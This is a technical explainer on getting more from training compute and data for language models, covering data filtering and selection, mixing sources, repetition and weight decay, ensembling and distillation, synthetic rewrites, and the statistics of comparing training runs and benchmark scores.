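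### When discarding data beats using all of it

Pruning usually aims to lose as little accuracy as possible, but it can also improve accuracy. Suppose we have 100 measurements of the same quantity, 90 with an error variance of 1 and 10 with an error variance of 11. The plain average of all 100 has a variance of 200/100², or 0.020. Dropping the ten noisy measurements lowers it to 90/90², or 0.011. Dropping a few measurements helps whenever their variance is more than twice the average variance, because the plain average gives noisy measurements as much weight as precise ones.

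Kolossov, Montanari and Tandon (2023), in *Towards a statistical theory of data selection under weak supervision*, proved more generally that training on a well-chosen part of the data can beat training on all of it when the model's assumptions are wrong and the selected examples all get equal weight. Discarding data can't help in this way if the assumptions are right.

Their theory also covers selection with an imperfect guide. The developer has many unlabeled examples and a surrogate, a model that predicts the labels better than chance. The surrogate helps to choose which examples to label and train on. Most earlier theory gave rarely chosen examples larger weights, as importance sampling does, to keep the estimate unbiased. This can waste much of the benefit. Suppose a developer fits a straight line through the origin to points spread evenly between −1 and 1, and can afford to use a tenth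 of them:

| Data used | Excess squared error, relative to using all the data |
|---|---|
| A random tenth | 10 |
| The best unbiased selection, with reweighting | 7.5 |
| The tenth farthest from the center, with equal weights | 3.7 |

Distant points determine the slope best, as do pilot runs at the two ends of a range. Reweighting reduces the distant points' influence. When the points are spread more unevenly, the reweighted selection can be more than 30 times worse.

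In an experiment on sorting images into two classes, Kolossov and colleagues matched the accuracy of training on about 34,000 images by training on as few as 40% of them, and some subsets gave higher accuracy than the full set. A surrogate model trained on 1,472 separate images guided the selection about as well as one trained on 14,720, and in some cases better. Their explanation is that a developer who treats a surrogate's predictions as true will choose examples that suit its mistakes. It is safer to choose examples that would work well even if the surrogate were wrong in the most damaging way.

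Selecting examples that the surrogate model was unsure about worked well in many settings. In some problems with many variables, though, easy examples worked better, and selecting only the hardest could fail badly. Neither theory covers a transformer trained on web text, so developers choose their filters by experiment.

### Quality filters and duplicates

Most text used to train language models comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Developers filter it with simple rules, and often then with a classifier that scores quality. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) measures how much of a random sample of the archive passes five common filters.

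| Filter | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|
| At least two common English words, such as "the" or "and" | 50.4% |
| Few repeated lines or phrases within a page | 45.3% |
| English text | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb (these three and similar rules) | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline (RefinedWeb, then removal of duplicates and a quality classifier) | 2.1% |

The classifier in DCLM-Baseline learned to distinguish two collections of clear explanations and answers from ordinary web text. It is small enough to score billions of pages. Filtering takes little compute compared with training. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which filtered out dangerous knowledge, reported that its whole pipeline used less than 1% of training compute.

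Removing duplicates saves compute because training on a second copy of a page takes as much compute as training on the first and usually teaches the model less. Exact copies are easy to find, but finding near copies, such as the same article with different menus around it, requires comparing overlapping phrases across the whole collection. DCLM-Baseline combines duplicate removal with the classifier, so comparisons with it don't isolate the compute saved by removing duplicates.

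A newer method, BETR, selects pages that resemble test questions. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes three steps:

1. Convert the practice questions of ten benchmarks and a sample of 10 million web documents into lists of numbers that capture their meaning.
2. Let each question rank the documents by similarity, and score each document by the best rank it gets from any question.
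3. Train a small classifier to recognize the top tenth, and use it to filter the full collection.

The team compared BETR with other filters by training more than 500 models with 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOP each. On the ten targeted benchmarks, BETR had an average compute-equivalent gain of 2.1 over DCLM-Baseline and 4.7 over no further filtering. The gain over no further filtering ranged from 1.8 on a pronoun resolution test to 10.4 on a school science test.

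These gains are partly specific to the benchmarks. In a larger test, with 7 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, BETR scored 66.5% on the targeted benchmarks and DCLM-Baseline scored 64.8%. On 39 other benchmarks, BETR scored 44.2% and DCLM-Baseline 46.3%. When BETR selected pages that resembled those 39 benchmarks and was tested on the original ten, it led DCLM-Baseline by only 0.2 points on one collection of web text and 0.7 on another. A developer who wants a generally capable model should therefore expect a gain much smaller than a factor of 2.1. The larger test also used only a tenth of Chinchilla's compute.

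### Fitting the mix of sources

Developers must also decide what share of the training text to take from each source, such as web pages, code, books and scientific papers. With 17 sources and shares in steps of 10%, there are more than 5 million possible mixes. RegMix, a widely used method, tries a few hundred at random and predicts how the rest would perform. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) describes the procedure and matches it to the mixture experiment, a classical statistical method for finding the best blend of ingredients.

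RegMix trains 512 models of a million parameters, each on a billion tokens with a different random mix of data sources. It then fits a regression to predict the loss from each source's share of the mix, and uses it to choose the mix with the lowest predicted loss from a large number of simulated ones. Under the 6ND rule, all 512 runs take 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or about $7 at the prices of the Chinchilla example. The true cost is much higher because the parameter count leaves out the layers that handle the vocabulary.

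*RegMix-D* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gets more information from each run by using the whole loss curve instead of only the final value. Its regression predicts the best data mix for each stage of training. On a billion-parameter model trained on 25 billion tokens, RegMix-D beat RegMix across 13 tasks even with 128 small models, a quarter of the original number.

All these methods assume that the mix that suits a tiny model also suits a large one, which the survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) identifies as the implicit assumption of the whole approach. This assumption is doubtful for difficult skills. According to *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026), very small runs tend to become inaccurate guides when the goals include mathematics and code, because such models have had too little training to show any ability in either. Many leading teams therefore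 run these experiments on mid-sized models, which require far more compute.

### How often small runs pick the better dataset

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well small training runs predict the results of larger ones. The team trained 1,050 models, using 14 sizes from 4 million to a billion parameters, 25 datasets, and three seeds for each combination of size and dataset. The datasets differed in their sources, filters and removal of duplicates. For every pair of datasets, the team checked whether the one that gave a small model higher average accuracy on ten benchmarks also did so for the billion-parameter model.

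Comparing models with 150 million parameters identified which of two datasets was better for a 1-billion-parameter model about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Every model trained on 100 tokens per parameter, so the smaller models used 15% of the tokens as well as 15% of the parameters, and therefore about 2% (0.15²) of the compute. Testing all 25 datasets at the small size takes a little more than half the compute of one large run.

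The team also tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws to runs of several sizes, but for the same compute, none was more accurate than ranking the datasets at a single size. In principle, scaling laws can predict when one dataset will overtake another as models grow, which a single-size ranking can't do.

The choice of measure mattered more. Small models often answer hard questions no better than chance, so their accuracy hardly differs between datasets, but the probability they give to the correct answer still differs. Using this probability, runs with only 0.01% of the larger model's compute were enough to identify the better dataset more than 80% of the time on several benchmarks, including MMLU and two coding tests. On two mathematics benchmarks, using either measure to predict which dataset would give the larger model higher accuracy was close to guessing.

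These results support using small runs to screen datasets first, but the largest models tested used only about a thousandth of Chinchilla's compute. A frontier developer who relies on 150-million-parameter runs extrapolates much further than Magnusson and colleagues did, so the ranking of datasets is more likely to change at full scale. Checking the method was also expensive. The whole project took 820,000 H100-hours, which would cost about $1.6 million at $2 an hour, more than the Chinchilla example.

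### Why the best filter depends on the budget

A strict data filter can improve accuracy in small training runs but reduce it in large ones, because it leaves too little data. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* with CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. They started with 128 million image-caption pairs and a popular filter that keeps the best 10%. After training on 128 million examples, counting repeats, accuracy was 7.5 points higher with the filtered data than with the unfiltered data. Beyond 450 million examples, accuracy was higher with the unfiltered data. By then, the model had seen each filtered pair about 35 times and each unfiltered pair fewer than four times.

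They explain this by the loss of value when examples are repeated, and assume that an example's usefulness halves after a fixed number of repeats. If a filtered pair is at first twice as useful as an unfiltered one, then after that many repeats it is worth no more than a new unfiltered pair. How strictly to filter therefore depends on how long training lasts. With a second filter, keeping the top 10% to 20% was best for the shortest runs and worst for the longest, where keeping 40% did better.

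The same shortage affects language models. Keeping a tenth of Nemotron-CC, one of the collections in the BETR experiments, leaves about 630 billion tokens. A training run on 15 trillion tokens, a typical amount for production models, would go through them 24 times. The same run would go through the 3.8 trillion tokens in DCLM-Baseline about four times.

Whether large models need looser filters even without repetition is disputed. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* reports that they do, and fits the best percentage of tokens to keep as

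best percentage = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25

where C is the training compute in FLOP. Ten thousand times the compute calls for keeping ten times as much of the data. The formula gives 4% at 10²⁰ FLOP and 35% at Chinchilla's compute. It reaches 100%, meaning no filter at all, near 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about what the largest Llama 3 model used. But the runs behind its scaling laws stopped at 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the high percentages are projections. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) ran similar experiments with a standard quality classifier and found no clear trend once it took random variation into account. It suggests that extrapolation explains the difference.

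Repetition may also harm language models less than the CLIP results imply. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) found that repeating a filtered dataset can beat one pass through the larger collection it came from, if the developer adjusts weight decay for the number of repeats.

Mohri and colleagues applied each of the five filters in the table above to 670 million tokens of raw Common Crawl, then trained models of several sizes on the raw text and on each filtered version for many passes. The smallest models did better on filtered data. Models with at least 330 million parameters, given enough training, did better on the raw text than on any filtered version. Large models even benefited from additional pages whose words were in random order, perhaps because the pages still showed which words occur together. Mohri and colleagues think a large enough model can keep what it learns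 from bad text separate from the rest.

However, the compute needed for raw text to outperform filtered text grows quickly with the size of the dataset. For a model with a billion parameters, raw text overtook RefinedWeb after about one pass through 670 million tokens, but needed about ten passes through 10 billion. Extrapolating to the full archive of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that raw text would overtake filtered text at about 10³⁰ FLOP. That is about 2,000 times the compute of the largest training run they cite, and would cost $2.2 trillion at the prices of the Chinchilla example. Filtering is therefore still the better choice at today's budgets.

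Duplicates also do less harm in the small samples than they would in the full archive. If a page is in the 670-million-token sample, the chance that any particular copy of it is there too is about 1 in 360,000, whereas the full archive contains every copy. The authors don't expect duplicates to change their general conclusion, but their experiments could hardly have detected the effect.

Pilot runs can test a filter fairly only if they repeat the data as often as the final run will. Suppose the final run will make four passes through 3.8 trillion filtered tokens. A pilot run on 15 billion tokens from the same set would repeat almost none of them, making a strict filter look better than it is. Cutting the pilot's filtered set to 3.8 billion tokens restores the four passes. Repetition may still affect a small model differently, since *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026)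 found that the best number of repeats rises with model size when the number of training tokens also grows.

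## Getting more from a fixed amount of data

A developer who has filtered the available text and still has compute left must get more from the same tokens. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that compute for pretraining, the basic stage of training on text, grows about fourfold a year, while web text grows 3%. At those rates, five years would bring about 1,000 times the compute but only 16% more text.

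The Stanford University team therefore looked for the best model it could train on a fixed amount of text with no limit on compute. It limited itself to 200 million tokens of web text, one seven-thousandth of Chinchilla's training data.

### Why repetition stops helping

The obvious approach is to train on the same text several times. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, describe an influential formula from 2023 by Muennighoff and colleagues, in which repeated text gradually loses its value:

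effective tokens = U × (1 + r × (1 − e^(−R/r)))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of extra passes, and r is a fitted constant. If r is 15, three extra passes are worth 2.7 passes through new text, but the total is never worth more than 16 times the original text, no matter how large R is. Muennighoff and colleagues concluded that up to about four passes through the same text are nearly as good as new text.

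Kim and colleagues found that too many passes can make a model worse, which this formula doesn't allow for. As they trained a model with 300 million parameters for more passes, its loss on new text fell and then rose, while its loss on the training text kept falling. This is overfitting, in which the model memorizes accidental details of its training text. Larger models didn't solve the problem, since one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The best loss with this standard recipe was 3.75. Muennighoff and colleagues had also seen overfitting, but they removed most of the affected runs before fitting their formula.

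### Weight decay as shrinkage

Weight decay limits overfitting by shrinking the parameters. Statisticians have long used shrinkage to improve noisy estimates. Suppose an estimate of a true value θ has a random error with variance σ². Multiplying the estimate by a number s between 0 and 1 gives

expected squared error = (1 − s)² × θ² + s² × σ²

The first term is the bias that shrinking adds, and the second is the variance that remains. If θ² and σ² are both 1, halving the estimate cuts the error from 1 to 0.5. With ten times the data, σ² is 0.1, and the best shrinkage reduces the error by only 9%. Strong shrinkage therefore helps most when data are scarce.

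Developers commonly set weight decay to 0.1, the value used for GPT-3. Kim and colleagues tuned it together with the learning rate and the number of passes, separately for each model size, until no single change lowered the loss. The best weight decay was 0.8 for a model with 150 million parameters and 3.2, about 30 times the usual value, for the two largest. With these settings, larger models were always better, and the losses followed

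loss = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

where N is in billions of parameters. Doubling the model's size roughly halves its distance from the projected limit of 3.43. The joint tuning is essential. When the team reused the smallest model's weight decay for the larger ones, the loss no longer fell steadily.

### Averaging many models

Ensembling trains several models that differ only in their seed and averages their predictions. Part of each model's error is shared by all of them, and part depends on the seed. Averaging K models leaves the shared part b unchanged and divides the other part v by K:

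loss ≈ b + v/K

Kim and colleagues' best single model with 300 million parameters had a loss of 3.57, and the projected limit for an ensemble of such models was 3.34. With b = 3.34 and v = 0.23, an ensemble of three should have a loss of 3.42. The actual three-model ensemble had a loss below 3.43, the limit for a single model of any size.

The best settings for one model aren't the best for an ensemble. Weight decay adds some bias to reduce variance, but averaging already removes variance. The team therefore halved the weight decay and doubled the number of passes. Each model then overfitted more and had a loss of 3.71 on its own, but the projected limit for the ensemble fell to 3.27. By the formula above, these settings are better for ensembles of more than three models.

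| Recipe for 200 million tokens | Loss | Data efficiency relative to the standard recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, best run | 3.75 | 1 |
| Strong weight decay, ever larger model | 3.43 (projected) | 2.29 |
| Ever more models of 300 million parameters | 3.34 (projected) | |
| The same, with retuned members | 3.27 (projected) | |
| Ever more and ever larger models | 3.17 (projected) | 5.17 |

The last column shows how many times more text the standard recipe would need to reach the same loss.

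### Putting the ensemble into one model

Running eight models takes eight times as much compute as running one. Distillation avoids this by training a single "student" on text that the "teacher" models generate. The teachers are an estimate of the distribution of web text, and the student can be trained on as many samples from that estimate as needed. Because these samples contain billions of varied tokens, the student is less likely to memorize the original 200 million.

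Kim and colleagues distilled eight retuned models, which together had a loss of 3.32, into one model with 300 million parameters. The student model's loss was 3.36, so it kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement over the best single model. It trained on nine batches of generated text for every batch of real text.

A student needs some real text to beat its teacher. With a single teacher whose loss was 3.71, a student of the same size reached a loss of 3.44 when trained on an equal mix of real and generated text, but only 4.07 when trained on generated text alone. One theory is that the student can beat its teacher because it starts from different random parameters and learns some patterns the teacher missed, so it resembles an ensemble of the two.

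### The price in compute

These methods take far more compute than ordinary training. The table applies the 6ND rule to models with 300 million parameters and uses the prices from the Chinchilla example. The last row includes training the teachers, generating 10 billion tokens and training the student on 33.4 billion tokens. No row includes the search for good settings.

| Training | Compute (FLOP) | Relative to one pass | Cost |
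|---|---|---|---|
| One model, one pass | 3.6 × 10¹⁷ | 1 | $0.81 |
| One model, 16 passes | 5.8 × 10¹⁸ | 16 | $13 |
| Eight models, 16 passes each | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ | 128 | $104 |
| Eight retuned models, 32 passes each | 9.2 × 10¹⁹ | 256 | $207 |
| Distilled model, including its teachers | 1.6 × 10²⁰ | 440 | $356 |

If fresh text were available, the compute for eight models at 16 passes could instead train one model of 620 million parameters on 12.4 billion tokens. The corrected Chinchilla formula predicts a loss of about 2.7 for that model. The comparison is rough because the formula comes from a different collection of text, but the gap between this loss and the ensemble's is large. An ensemble's data efficiency is well above 1, but its compute-equivalent gain relative to training on fresh text is well below 1, so it is a poor choice for a developer who is short of compute rather than text.

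### How reliable the fivefold figure is

The 5.17-fold data efficiency is a projection that no finished model achieved. Kim and colleagues first projected the loss of an ensemble of infinitely many models at each of four model sizes, then projected those losses to infinite model size. They compared the result with a curve fitted to the standard recipe's best losses. Their best finished ensemble, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, was 3.75 times as data-efficient as the standard recipe, and their best single model was 2.09 times as data-efficient.

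Small errors in the projected loss matter because loss falls slowly as data increase. On the fitted curves, the loss above the minimum possible shrinks roughly as D^(−0.235), and the minimum is about 1.92. The data efficiency is then

((3.75 − 1.92)/(3.17 − 1.92))^(1/0.235) ≈ 5.1

If the true limit were 3.27 instead of 3.17, the result would be about 3.6. Refitting the limit for single models with other seeds changed it by at most 0.02, but the team didn't repeat this check for projections built on other projections. The team advises treating all the limits as rough estimates.

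The experiments are also small. The team repeated them with up to 1.6 billion tokens and found a more than fivefold gain at every amount. The fitted curves for the different recipes have similar exponents and minimums, which suggests that the gain would stay constant with more data. But each curve is fitted to only four amounts of text, and a production run on 15 trillion tokens uses more than 9,000 times as much text as the largest.

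### The 17.5-fold figure for mathematics

Kim and colleagues also continued training the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on mathematical web pages. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 39.2% for a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens. The team reports this as a 17.5-fold improvement in data efficiency.

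The comparison favors the ensemble because its members used a batch size of 64, while the model trained on all the data kept the original 512. On 4 billion tokens, the smaller batches alone raised accuracy from 30.6% to 34.5%. If they had helped the larger run even a third as much, they would have erased most or all of the ensemble's lead. The 17.5 figure therefore reflects a better batch size as well as repetition and ensembling.

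The compute figures are more encouraging here. Four models, each trained for four passes through the 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.4% and processed 64 billion tokens in total, less than the single model's 73 billion. Averaging the parameters of eight models into one gave 41.3%, and the resulting model takes no more compute to run than any of the eight. Averaging parameters works because all the models start from the same trained parameters. For models trained from scratch, it gave results close to guessing.

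### What later work adds on repetition

Lovelace and colleagues kept the usual scaling law but added a penalty for overfitting. In its simplest form, the penalty is

P × R × N/U

where P is a fitted constant and R is again the number of extra passes. Doubling the model's size doubles the penalty, and doubling the unique text halves it. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut P by about 70%. A fuller version of the formula also gave better advice on how to spend a budget. For 500 million tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, it recommended a model of 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, while the 2023 formula recommended 950 million parameters and seven passes. The larger model had a loss about 0.09 lower.

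Weak regularization can also make a competing method look better than it is. Earlier studies had found that diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly hidden tokens, beat ordinary ones when text is scarce. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reproduced this at the usual weight decay, with losses of 3.60 and 3.88. Strong weight decay lowered them to 3.48 and 3.42, and most of the advantage disappeared. Hiding random tokens during ordinary training still helped somewhat, about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text, but it required a second forward pass on each batch.

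Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition directly, by finding how much fresh text would give the same loss. Tokens in a second pass were worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as fresh ones. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half after about

2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

passes, where D includes the repeats. That is between five and six passes at 20 tokens per parameter and about ten at 300.

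Their results also explain why earlier studies disagreed about large models. With a fixed amount of text, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. When the text grew in proportion to the model, the best number hardly changed. Chai and Xiong used one training recipe throughout, and stronger weight decay might allow more passes. Repetition can be more useful in later stages of training. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that when a model learns from long worked solutions, many passes through a small set can beat one pass through a larger set for the same compute.

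### When an ensemble is worth its compute

Kim and colleagues assumed unlimited compute, so they did not address when a developer with a limited budget should train a second model. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) fits a scaling law that includes the number of models. With 100 million tokens and fixed weight decay, the loss reached a minimum of 3.35 at 10¹⁹ FLOP and rose with more compute. Adjusting weight decay for each run and adding ensembles lowered the loss to 3.27 at the same compute and below 3.20 at ten times as much.

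According to their rule of thumb, a second model is worthwhile once the budget exceeds

1.4 × 10⁴ × U^1.9

Ensembles become useful above a compute threshold that rises with the amount of data. The threshold is 2.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for 100 million tokens, or about $50 at the prices of the Chinchilla example. For a specialist collection of 10 billion tokens, it is 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, or about $310,000. For 15 trillion tokens, it is 1.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 4,000 times the compute of the largest Llama 3 model. The experiments covered only 25 to 400 million tokens, so the last figure is a very long extrapolation. Still, the rule suggests that ensembles will become useful for scarce material, such as mathematics or less common languages, long before they do for general web text.

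Ensembles that need less compute to train would lower the threshold. *q0* (2026) takes ensemble members from successive stages of one training run instead of training each from scratch. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) explains mathematically why averaging reduces the late rise in loss. Its experiments also show that ensembles can beat a wider or deeper single model with the same total parameters and training tokens.

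### Synthetic text as a substitute

Developers can also use spare compute to generate new training text, usually by having a language model rewrite existing pages in another style. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the Stanford study with the same lead authors, tested this method. It again used 200 million real tokens, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 rewrote each page up to 32 times as an encyclopedia article. The loss fell from 3.55 to 3.41, as much as it would have with 1.48 times as much real text. Joining all the versions of a page into one long document raised this factor to 1.64. Inserting explanations that connect each part of the original page to the next raised it to 1.80. Ensembling lowered the loss further.

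These factors exclude the much larger body of text that Llama 3.1 was trained on, and some of the benefit may come from Llama 3.1's knowledge. The team doubts this is the main explanation, because a student five times as large gained more from the same rewrites. Writing 32 versions of 164,000 pages also takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, more than training eight models for 16 passes.

*Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) includes the compute used for rewriting in its budgets. Reading a page and writing a new version takes about 4 FLOP per token for each of the rewriting model's parameters. If the rewriting model and the model in training both have N parameters, a rewritten token takes 10N FLOP in total instead of 6N. With plentiful real text and a small rewriting model, the best share of rewritten text rose from under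 10% at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to 32% at 10²² FLOP.

Another experiment tested whether rewriting helps without a stronger model's knowledge. It limited the real text to 5 billion tokens and trained each rewriting model only on that text and 1,000 sample rewrites by a stronger model. At every size from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, a model trained partly on the resulting rewrites beat the best model trained only on the real text. The compute budgets don't include training the rewriting model. The comparison may also overstate the benefit of rewriting, since the models trained only on real text began to overfit after about three passes, and stronger regularization might have helped them.

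Rewritten text works best when mixed with real text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), a study of more than 1,000 models, found that with larger amounts of training data, models trained on one-third rewritten and two-thirds real text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on real text alone. Training on rewritten text alone was no faster than training on real text. This speedup doesn't include the compute used to generate the rewritten text. Mixtures with textbook-style material that a model wrote from scratch showed signs of model collapse, in which training on generated text makes models worse. *BeyondWeb* (2025), which applied rewriting to training on trillions of tokens, outperformed other public synthetic datasets, but only by combining many choices about sources, styles and formats that each had a modest effect.

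## Comparing models with fewer runs and fewer test questions

A lucky random seed can make a new data filter or a stronger weight decay look better than it is. At the prices in the Chinchilla example, comparing two methods would cost $2.6 million with one seed each and $7.9 million with three, so researchers often train each method only once or a few times.

Comparing methods with a single run each can make a useless idea look good. Suppose the loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.01. The difference between two runs then has a standard deviation of 0.01 × √2, or about 0.014. An idea that has no effect has a 10% chance of appearing to lower the loss by at least 0.018, the reduction equivalent to a compute-equivalent gain of 2 in the Chinchilla example. A team that tests 20 such ideas can expect two false discoveries. With three seeds per method, the expected number falls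 to about 0.3.

Each false discovery uses more compute later, when the team tests the idea at a larger scale and other groups try to build on it. Bad luck with seeds can also make researchers reject a method that works. Testing 20 ideas and a baseline with three seeds each takes 63 runs. The team needs only 27 if it runs everything once, then repeats the baseline and the two best-scoring ideas with two new seeds each. It should judge those two ideas on the new runs alone, because it picked them partly for their luck in the first round.

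### Varying more than the seed

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured how much different sources of randomness contribute to the variance in benchmark results. They used five tasks: two in image recognition, two in language and one in predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune molecule. For most sources, they trained 200 times, varying only that source. The choice of examples for training and testing caused the most variance. The starting parameters generally caused less than half as much, and repeating the hyperparameter search caused about as much as the starting parameters.

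An ideal comparison would repeat everything, including the hyperparameter search, for every run. Ten runs with a search of 200 trials each would take 2,000 trainings. Searching once and reusing the settings takes only 210, but runs that share the same choices also share part of their error. If the errors of any two runs have a correlation of ρ, the average of k runs has

variance = σ² × (1/k + ρ × (k − 1)/k)

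where σ² is the variance of a single run. With a correlation of 0.5, the variance never falls below half of σ², so even 100 runs are worth only two independent ones.

Varying only the starting parameters, which was the usual practice, made any number of runs worth about two ideal ones on the task where it worked best. When Bouthillier and colleagues also varied the data split, the order of examples and every other random choice except the hyperparameters, 100 runs were worth between 2 and 100 ideal ones, depending on the task. These 100 runs took 21 hours and used 51 times less compute than the ideal method, which took 1,070 hours. Varying the extra sources required no additional compute.

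They then simulated how often common decision rules go wrong. Comparing single runs produced a false winner about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of the improvements large enough to matter. Averaging 50 runs missed about 90%, because researchers kept the threshold at about two standard deviations of a single run, even though the averages were much more precise. A better rule is to compare two methods in paired runs and accept one if its share of wins is reliably above 50% and could plausibly exceed 75%. This rule had a false positive rate of about 5% and missed about 30% of the improvements.

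The models in this study were small. Frontier developers can follow the advice most easily in pilot runs, where they can change the data order and the sample of text along with the starting parameters.

### Reinforcement learning with a handful of runs

Reinforcement learning is especially noisy, because chance also affects which actions a model tries and therefore what it learns from. Repeating runs also takes a lot of compute. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) reports that five runs on each of more than 50 Atari video games took over 1,000 GPU-days. Most studies used three to ten runs.

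To find out what comparisons based on few runs miss, one study ran five published algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then repeatedly drew smaller sets of those runs at random. The usual summary, the median score across games, needed 50 to 100 runs to be reliable, though many researchers thought 20 or 30 were enough. Detecting a 25% improvement in the median took 25 runs, and detecting a 10% improvement took 100. The published scores probably ranked one pair of algorithms in the wrong order.

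Since few teams have the compute for 100 runs, Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting a range instead of a single score. They use the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the runs within each game and recalculates the score. The middle 95% of these scores form a confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true score.

They also replace the median with the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. For the scores 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 9.9, the interquartile mean is 0.35, while the ordinary mean is 1.5, almost entirely because of one game. The interquartile mean varies less between sets of runs than the median does, so it needs fewer runs.

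*Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) notes that small numbers of runs remain common. It reports intervals of 1.96 × σ/√n around the mean of n runs, a formula that suits large samples. With three runs, the multiplier should be 4.3, not 1.96, because three results give only a rough estimate of σ. The resampling method also produces intervals that are too narrow with three runs.

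### How many questions a comparison needs

Test scores have random errors too, because another set of questions would have given a different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating the questions as a random sample of all those that could test the same skill. For a model that answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error, or typical random error, is

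standard error = √(p × (1 − p)/n)

At 80% accuracy on 1,000 questions, this is 1.3 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval extends about 2.5 points either way.

Suppose a developer wants to detect a one-point difference between two models near 80% accuracy. The usual standard allows a 5% chance of finding a difference where there is none (the significance level) and requires an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). To meet both conditions, the true difference must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. If the models answer separate sets of questions, each contributes a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 per question, so

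n = 2.80² × (0.16 + 0.16)/0.01² ≈ 25,000 questions per model

Giving both models the same questions removes much of this noise, because a set that happens to be hard lowers both scores. Suppose the models differ on 8% of the questions, with only the better model right on 4.5% and only the other right on 3.5%. The difference between their scores on a question is then 1, −1 or 0, with a variance of 0.08 − 0.01² = 0.0799, and

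n = 2.80² × 0.0799/0.01² ≈ 6,300 questions

The two models give 12,600 answers in total instead of 50,000. If they differed on 16% of the questions, each model would have to answer about 12,500. MMLU, with 14,000 questions, is large enough for either paired comparison but too small for the unpaired one.

These figures assume that the questions are independent. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several of its questions wrong. Miller found that the true standard error on DROP was three times the one calculated by assuming independence, so the test is only as informative as about 1,000 independent questions.

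A model's answers to the same question also vary from one attempt to the next. In Miller's example, where difficulty is spread evenly, a second answer to every question cuts the variance by a third. Using the same compute to double the number of questions cuts it by half, so repeated answers make sense mainly when questions are scarce. For multiple-choice questions that need no written reasoning, the developer can remove this randomness by recording the probability the model gives to the right answer, which takes one forward pass. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that pairing can let developers detect differences several times smaller, especially when answers vary more than questions do.

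Adding test questions does not remove the randomness of training. If accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, two runs of the same method will differ by at least a point almost a third of the time. A test with 6,300 questions can detect that difference, but a developer would be wrong to attribute it to the method.

### Choosing the most informative questions

Some questions tell a developer more than others. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, describes each question by its difficulty b and its discrimination a, which is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. For a model with ability θ,

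chance of a right answer = 1/(1 + e^(−a × (θ − b)))

If p is this chance, the information the question gives about the model's ability is a² × p × (1 − p). The standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information.

| Question | a | θ − b | Chance of a right answer | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right difficulty, high discrimination | 2 | 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
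| Right difficulty, lower discrimination | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Much too easy, high discrimination | 2 | 2 | 98% | 0.07 |

One question of the first kind gives as much information as 14 of the last kind. Researchers estimate a and b from the answers of models already run on the whole test, so a short version is possible only after others have paid for many full evaluations.

Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, used the published results of 395 models. They grouped MMLU's questions into 100 clusters with similar fitted properties, kept the most typical question from each and weighted it by the size of its cluster. They then estimated a new model's ability from its 100 answers and used that estimate to predict its answers to the other questions. The resulting scores were on average within about two points of the full MMLU score, and almost always within four.

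Testing on 100 carefully selected questions cuts the number of questions by a factor of 140, but most of the saving comes from accepting a less precise score. For a model with 80% accuracy, 100 random questions would give an average error of about 3.2 points, and about 250 would match the two-point error of the selected set. Careful selection therefore reduces the number of questions by a factor of about 2.5 in this case.

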